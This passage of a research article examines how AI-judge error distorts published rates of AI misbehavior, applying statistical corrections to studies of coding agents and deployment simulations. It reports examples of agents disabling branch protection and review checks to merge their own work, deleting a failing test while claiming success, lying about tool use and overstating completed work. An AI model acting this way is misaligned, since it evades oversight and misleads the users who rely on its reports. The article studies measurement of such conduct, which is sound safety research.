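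If people check only the cases a judge flagged, the result is a minimum, because it leaves out the cases the judge missed. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for risky combinations of agent skills, and its scanner produced 78,878 flags. People checked 200 of them, chosen to cover every risk pattern. The weighted share that was valid was 18.2%, with an interval from 11.3% to 27.4%, which implies about 14,000 valid flags.

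### When the true rate changes

Old predictive values give the wrong answer once the true rate has changed. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for national statistical offices, which may train a classifier once and use it for years. One of its examples is counting houses with solar panels from aerial photographs. If the labeled sample comes from the same population as the count, correcting with predictive values always gives a lower mean squared error than correcting with sensitivity and specificity. But if the true rate has changed since the labeling, the estimate stays too close to the old rate, and adding more old labels does not reduce that error.

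The lag is large when misbehavior is rare. By the formula in Meertens and colleagues, our judge's estimate would move by only about 7% of any change in the true rate. The next table compares the methods after experts have labeled 10,000 random transcripts. The standard errors are for a true rate of 0.2%. The last column shows the average estimate if the true rate then doubles to 0.4% and the developer runs the judge on new traffic without new human labels.

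| Method | What has to stay the same | Standard error | Estimate when the true rate is 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The true rate | 0.045 points | 0.20% |
| Predictive values | Share of flagged and of unflagged transcripts that are real | 0.043 points | 0.21% |
| PPI++ | Average human label minus λ times the judge's label | 0.043 points | 0.21% |
| PPI | Average gap between the judge's and the human labels | 0.14 points | 0.38% |
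| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.16 points | 0.40% |

PPI++ and predictive values have small standard errors because they give the judge very little weight, so their estimates mostly repeat the old human count and barely change when misbehavior doubles. Rogan-Gladen relies on the judge for any change, so its estimate responds to the doubling but is imprecise, because it includes all the noise in the judge's false-positive rate. Even so, the old predictive values would give a smaller typical error than Rogan-Gladen until the true rate rose to about 0.37%.

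A developer who can label a fresh sample from every release should therefore use predictive values and oversample the items the judge flagged. The Rogan-Gladen estimator makes more sense for releases that nobody has labeled, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new model.

Rare behavior causes another problem for PPI, because its labeled sample has to come from live traffic and so contains very few real cases. With 200 random labels and a true rate of 0.2%, there is a 67% chance that none of the 200 contains misbehavior. In that case, PPI++ sets its weight to zero and reports a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Ordinary PPI could still give a nonzero estimate, but each additional judge flag in the sample would lower it by half a percentage point. Rogan-Gladen can take its sensitivity from constructed cases, so it needs live traffic only for specificity. Chen and colleagues'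 simulations do not cover rates this low, since their lowest true rate was 10%.

### Does the judge save any human work?

If people have to label a sample anyway, the developer could publish the rate in that sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of random human labels, assuming the judge can read unlimited transcripts for free. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity is more precise only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 0.2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.14% to be more precise than the human labels. Our judge has a false-positive rate of 2%, so with the Rogan-Gladen correction it would need about 13 times as many human labels as a plain human count to reach the same precision.

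Current judges often fail this test on common outcomes too. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven judges on Chatbot Arena and none passed, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues had eight language models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model on each of two benchmarks. The judge saved human labels in 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

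High overall accuracy did not guarantee that a judge would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as a direct count. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and correcting its verdicts would take about 30% fewer labels than a direct count. GPT-5.5 answers most questions correctly, so a judge that usually agrees with it will have high accuracy even if it isn't good at spotting mistakes. These comparisons also leave out the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure the judge on, which would be the largest part of the work when misbehavior is rare.

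PPI++ can't do much worse than the human sample alone in the long run, but it gains little when the judge predicts human labels poorly. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges' scores with workers' ratings, found that the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. That limits the possible reduction in standard error to about 4.3%, and the typical reduction was zero. PPI++ also gains little from our judge. The judge catches 90% of misbehavior, but so few of its flags are correct that its verdicts explain only 7% of the variation in the expert labels.

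*The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents to answer questions, added up to 5,000 judge-labeled examples to 200 human-labeled ones. The judge had a high false-positive rate, and the extra labels could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation. For rare misbehavior, using the judge to choose which transcripts people read saves far more work than using its labels to estimate the rate.

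### Comparing models with a weak judge

The earlier biology comparison, in which shared error rates widened a false gap between two models, comes from a larger case study by Fiedler. Qwen 2.5 was the existing model with human labels, and Gemma 3 was the new one without them. Two judges graded both models' answers to math and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and the judges' J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points. The PPI++ column uses human labels for both models.

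| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.7 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.3 |

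Gemma 3 was the better model in every row, but correcting with shared error rates made it look like the worse one, and all four 95% intervals from that correction excluded zero. Each corrected result was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

In biology, the judges' J values alone would have warned a careful developer. The math result is more worrying because the usual check would have passed. The difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance for both judges. Fiedler derives the error that sharing causes, where Δ is the judge's rate on the new model minus its rate on the old one, J is its value on the old model and π is the new model's accuracy:

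bias = (π × ΔSe − (1 − π) × ΔSp) / J

Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity in math were both 6 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3's accuracy was 73.8%, so the formula gives a bias of about −5.4 points, which is most of the 7.3-point error in Gemma 3's corrected accuracy. Failing to detect a difference in J is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe.

PPI++ did much better in math, where its intervals contained the true difference. In biology it got the direction right, but its estimate of Gemma 3's lead was almost three times too large, and its intervals did not contain the true difference. PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight, so the result depends mainly on the human-labeled third of the questions, and Gemma 3 probably did unusually well on those.

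Fiedler's simulations test the two causes of failure separately. As J falls, Rogan-Gladen becomes unstable even if each model has its own error rates, while PPI++ relies more on the human labels and its coverage stays close to nominal. When the judge's J is 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, using the same error rates for both gives a larger bias and lower coverage than no correction.

PPI++ has the same problem if it reuses one model's human labels for another. The judge's rates on two models differ by J times the difference in their true rates, so the weight λ has to be 1/J to recover the true difference. With this weight, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula. Any method that compares models using only one model's human labels has to divide by J, which magnifies any change in the judge's errors between the models.

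When misbehavior is rare, most of the bias comes from specificity. If both models misbehave in 0.2% of transcripts but our judge wrongly flags 2.1% of the new model's clean transcripts instead of 2.0%, the shared correction would give the new model a rate of 0.31%. To rule out such a small difference in false positive rates, experts would have to label well over 100,000 clean transcripts from each model.

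## What published misbehavior rates can bear

Transluce, OpenAI, and Tang and colleagues have published major measurements of AI misbehavior in real use, but none of them reports the sensitivity and specificity needed to calculate corrected rates. Readers can still work out how much reviewer error would account for an entire published rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero when the false-positive rate equals the observed rate, so readers can ask whether the AI judge could plausibly have had a false-positive rate that high.

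### Severe cases in public coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions (about 95 of 4,990) and severe overselling in 1.8% (about 86 of 4,788). A false-positive rate just under 2% would produce both figures even if no session contained either behavior.

The judge was Claude Opus 5, working from a detailed rubric for each behavior. Another model, Claude Fable, drafted each rubric from a short description of the behavior and some annotated transcripts. Transluce's researchers reviewed and rewrote the draft, tried it on 100 random sessions, read the cases the judge had called severe, and revised the rubric again. They also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of transcripts they had labeled by hand. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every severe flag by writing the strongest argument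 that the behavior was absent and then deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric once more.

All of this probably removed many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many were left. At the published rates, 100 sessions would contain only one or two severe flags for each behavior, so a round of spot checks on a nearly finished rubric covered very few cases. The hand-labeled set would have to be fairly large to help. Even if the judge raised no false severe flags on 100 clean sessions, its false-positive rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1.9% would take about 160 clean sessions without a false severe flag.

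The skeptic makes a 2% false-positive rate less likely. If it let through one false alarm in four, the judge would have had to flag 7.6% of clean sessions as severe for 1.9% to remain flagged. But Transluce describes the skeptic as a step in refining the rubric and doesn't report how many flags it overturned, so its effect on the published rates is unknown.

Some of the flags are certainly real. In one session, the main branch of the code was protected, and a merge required an approving review and a passing automatic check. The agent told the user only that it was merging. The log contains the commands it then used to switch off both requirements, merge its own work and switch them back on. In another session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. The true rates are therefore above zero, but it remains uncertain how many of the roughly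 180 flags are as clear as these.

The SWE-chat sessions are public, so one expert could find that out in 24 to 36 hours by rereading all the severe flags, at 8 to 12 minutes per transcript.

Rereading the flagged cases wouldn't reveal the ones the judge missed. Misses are likely because, under the rubric, the judge should call a case severe only on strong evidence from the transcript and treat anything unknown as not severe. Transluce found that without the full codebase it often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. If the judge caught half of the severe cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate of severe monitor evasion would be 3.8%.

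The rate also depends on what counts as permission. The rubric counts a bypassed check even if the agent disclosed the bypass or the check was faulty. Some users didn't seem to mind. One agent repeatedly overrode branch protection to merge its changes, and the user responded by asking for more changes. A reviewer who took that as consent would report a lower rate, and correcting for reviewer error wouldn't show which definition is better.

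### The near-zero rate in Transluce's own sessions

The best evidence against a 2% false-positive rate comes from Transluce's own coding sessions, where the same judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions and severe overselling in 0.1% of 3,627. Allowing for rounding, it flagged at most one session for monitor evasion and between two and five for overselling. Even if every flag was false, the judge's false-positive rate on these sessions is very probably below 0.13% for severe monitor evasion and below 0.3% for severe overselling.

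If those limits also held for SWE-chat, we would expect at most about 6 of the 95 monitor evasion flags and 14 of the 86 overselling flags to be false, so nearly all of the published rate would reflect real misbehavior.

Whether the limits carry over depends on how often the judge could make a mistake in each kind of session. Under the monitor evasion rubric, the judge first determines whether the session contains any check on the agent's work, such as a required review or an automatic test. If there is none, the verdict is "absent", and a false flag is almost impossible. A collection in which few sessions have checks will therefore produce few false flags, even if the judge is often wrong about the sessions that do have them.

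For false alarms to explain the whole 1.9%, opportunities for a false flag would need to be about 15 times as common in SWE-chat sessions as in Transluce's own. This would happen if, for example, 60% of SWE-chat sessions had an applicable check but only 4% of Transluce's did, and the judge wrongly flagged about 3% of clean sessions with a check. A gap that wide seems unlikely, because the rubric counts ordinary tools as checks, such as the automatic tests that many software teams run before a commit. A smaller gap is quite plausible, and could mean that a substantial minority of the flags are false.

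Transluce suggests that one user's high count may be due to the explicit review rules in that person's sessions. More rules create more chances both for the agent to break one and for the judge to report a violation that didn't happen, so the high count alone doesn't show how much the agent actually misbehaved.

Transluce could make the comparison much fairer by reporting what share of the sessions with at least one applicable check were flagged. The judge already has to list these checks in its written analysis. If 60% of SWE-chat sessions had at least one, the severe rate among those sessions would be about 3.2%, and readers could compare it with the corresponding rate in Transluce's own traffic.

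The limit for overselling carries over better, because almost every coding agent tells its user what it has done, which gives the judge claims to check in almost every session. For false severe flags to explain the whole 1.8%, SWE-chat sessions would still have to offer about six times as many opportunities for them. Longer sessions and more frequent deployments could account for part of that difference, since the rubric treats an overclaim as severe if it covers untested code that has gone live.

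### Forecasts and production rates from the same judge

OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to predict how often a new model will misbehave before its release. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same judge applied the same instructions to the new model's real replies, and the researchers compared the two rates.

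For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 production rates were below 100 per 100,000 replies. The highest was 322, for fabricated facts. OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions for earlier safety reports, but the study doesn't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

The production rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so a false-positive rate of 0.0037% would account for every flag. To rule that out from clean replies alone, experts would have to label about 81,000 of them without finding a false flag. Rereading the flags would be far easier, since a sample of 700,000 replies would contain only about 26. The rate for misrepresented work was 259 per 100,000, so about 1,160 clean replies without a false flag would be enough to show that some of the cases are real.

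OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit concerns sample size, but measuring a behavior that rare would also require a false-positive rate well below 0.0005%.

The summary reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. This is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but weak evidence that either rate is correct, because the same judge produced both. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean replies. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 in production, the judge will flag about 104 replies per 100,000 in the simulation and 116 in production. The forecast looks accurate to within 12%, even though the true rate in production is four times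 the rate in the simulation.

Missed cases can have a similar effect. If the judge caught only one in ten real cases in both the forecast and the production data, the two rates could match exactly while each was a tenth of the true rate.

In one of OpenAI's own measurements, two groups with completely different true rates had nearly the same measured rate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. The correct figures were essentially 0% and 100%, since every simulated conversation was part of a test. The detector's J is about −0.003, so it did no better than chance. This was a welcome result for OpenAI because it suggests that models can't easily recognize the simulation. But anyone who took the two percentages as estimates of how many conversations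 were tests would conclude that the two groups were nearly identical.

### What changes between models can rule out

Forecasts and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model release. The judge's errors may explain part of this correlation. Each category has its own grading instructions and therefore its own false-positive rate, and a category with a high false-positive rate will have a high forecast and a high production rate regardless of how often the models misbehave.

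Changes from one model to the next are more informative. If the judge's false-positive rate for a category stays the same across models, it can't be higher than the lowest rate measured for that category. Anything above that lowest rate must come from real cases, apart from chance variation. The next table applies this to four categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in production | Minimum share of GPT-5.4's production rate that is real, if the false-positive rate is constant |
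|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256 | 281 | 259 | 1% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 | 1% |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 69% |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 95% |

For misrepresented work, the forecast was close to the production rate, but we can learn almost nothing about the judge from this. All three figures are similar, so nearly all the flagged cases could be false alarms. For lying about tools, the rate tripled between models and the simulation predicted the increase, which a constant false-positive rate can't explain.

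In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. This failed forecast is still a more useful test of the judge than the accurate ones, because the judge flagged so few simulated replies that its false-positive rate on them must be very low.

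These minimums no longer hold if the false-positive rate differs between models. For example, GPT-5.4 might describe its tool use in a way that the judge often mistakes for lying. The simulated replies would then have the same wording as the real ones, and the judge would make the same mistake on both. The forecast would correctly predict an increase in flags even if the model lied no more often than before.

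Sheahan and Carroll found a similar pattern when they replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with the public WildChat collection. In each category, they ranked five OpenAI models by their rate on WildChat and by their rate in production. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, much higher than chance would produce. They conclude that the WildChat results don't merely reflect fixed quirks of the dataset or the judge. They are right about fixed quirks, but the comparison can't detect a judge that reacts differently to different models, because it would do so on both WildChat and production conversations.

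In the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, which include misrepresented work, forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Outside researchers who rely on old chat data would therefore have the most trouble forecasting the kind of misbehavior in the running example.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behavior in replies from 15 models made by four companies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with a judge based on OpenAI's o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairwise rankings, but that test would not reveal a bias that both judges share. A judge from another company would be a stronger check.

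Sensitivity may also change between releases. OpenAI defines fabricated facts as information that a model presents as true even though its written reasoning indicates otherwise. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the judge will miss more cases, and the measured rate will fall even if the model fabricates as often as before.

### What precision leaves unknown

Tang and colleagues report the precision of 0.93 mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.96, rather than a false-positive rate. Multiplying the precision by the 16,118 episodes they kept gives about 15,000 genuine ones, with an interval from about 14,300 to 15,500. This is a useful minimum because it corrects for false alarms without our having to know the specificity.

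To get the total number of episodes, we also need sensitivity:

real episodes = precision × reported episodes / sensitivity

There were about 16,700 episodes if the method caught 90% of them and about 30,000 if it caught half. A precision of 0.93 is equally compatible with both. Precision also doesn't measure how many of the 13,778 episodes discarded by the second automated pass were genuine. If a tenth were, that pass alone wrongly discarded about 1,400.

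The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct the episode count, because it uses specificity, which requires a count of clean cases. A session has no fixed number of places where an episode could have occurred but didn't. To use the formula, Tang and colleagues would have to count sessions with at least one episode and have experts check both flagged and unflagged sessions. One session can contain several episodes, so 15,000 episodes in 20,574 sessions doesn't mean that 73% of sessions went wrong.

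Their definition also leaves out misbehavior that the developer silently fixed or never noticed, because an episode counts only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the chat. The method therefore can't find the most successful deception, such as a false report that the developer believed, however accurately the model applies the definition.

The overall precision may not hold for every type of episode either. About 23% of the episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting, so the 200 that the experts checked probably included about 45 of that type. The experts rejected about 14 of the 200. If all 14 involved inaccurate self-reporting, the precision for that type would be only 69%. This is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the overall precision.

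Taken at face value, Tang and colleagues' results give about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions. This is ten times Transluce's rate of severe overselling, although both studies used sessions from SWE-chat. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Tang and colleagues count episodes of any severity that drew an objection from the user, while Transluce counts sessions with a severe case, whether or not the user objected. This difference in what they count could easily affect the rates more than any counting errors do.

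A published percentage about misbehavior may not measure how often the misbehavior occurs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 claims from agents' inaccurate reports into categories. In one of these claims, an agent that had added four tasks to a list of six reported a total of 14. The largest category, overstating success, contains 69.3% of the claims. That figure is a share of inaccurate claims, so it doesn't mean that agents overstate their success in 69.3% of sessions.

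### How much error each figure can tolerate

Published percentages also come from different kinds of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and internal deployment, deployment simulation, and adversarial auditing. A failure rate from an adversarial audit depends on how hard the auditors tried to provoke the model, so correcting it for reviewer error would not make it a rate for ordinary use. The next table therefore includes only rates from real use.

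The table's last three columns show rates corrected with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Each heading gives the assumed sensitivity, followed by the assumed specificity. Neither Transluce nor OpenAI measured these values, and the true ones may differ from row to row.

| Measurement | Observed rate | False-positive rate that reduces the estimate to zero | Assuming 80% and 99% | Assuming 80% and 99.9% | Assuming 50% and 100% |
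|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion, SWE-chat sessions | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Severe overselling, SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% | 0.1% | −1.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Misrepresented work, GPT-5.4 replies | 0.259% | 0.259% | −0.94% | 0.20% | 0.52% |
| Lying about tools, GPT-5.4 replies | 0.207% | 0.207% | −1.0% | 0.13% | 0.41% |
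| Unsafe replies about self-harm, GPT-5.4 | 0.0037% | 0.0037% | −1.3% | −0.12% | 0.0074% |

With samples this large, a clearly negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is too low for that traffic. This rules out a specificity of 99% for the last four rows, and even 99.9% for the self-harm category. For the SWE-chat sessions, 99% is possible and would mean that slightly more than half of the flags were false. The estimates there would still be at least 1% after correcting for missed cases, and the low rates in Transluce's own sessions suggest that the judge's specificity is above 99%. For misrepresented work, the assumptions that remain possible give estimates from 0.20% to 0.52%, and a false-positive rate of 0.259% would reduce the estimate to zero.
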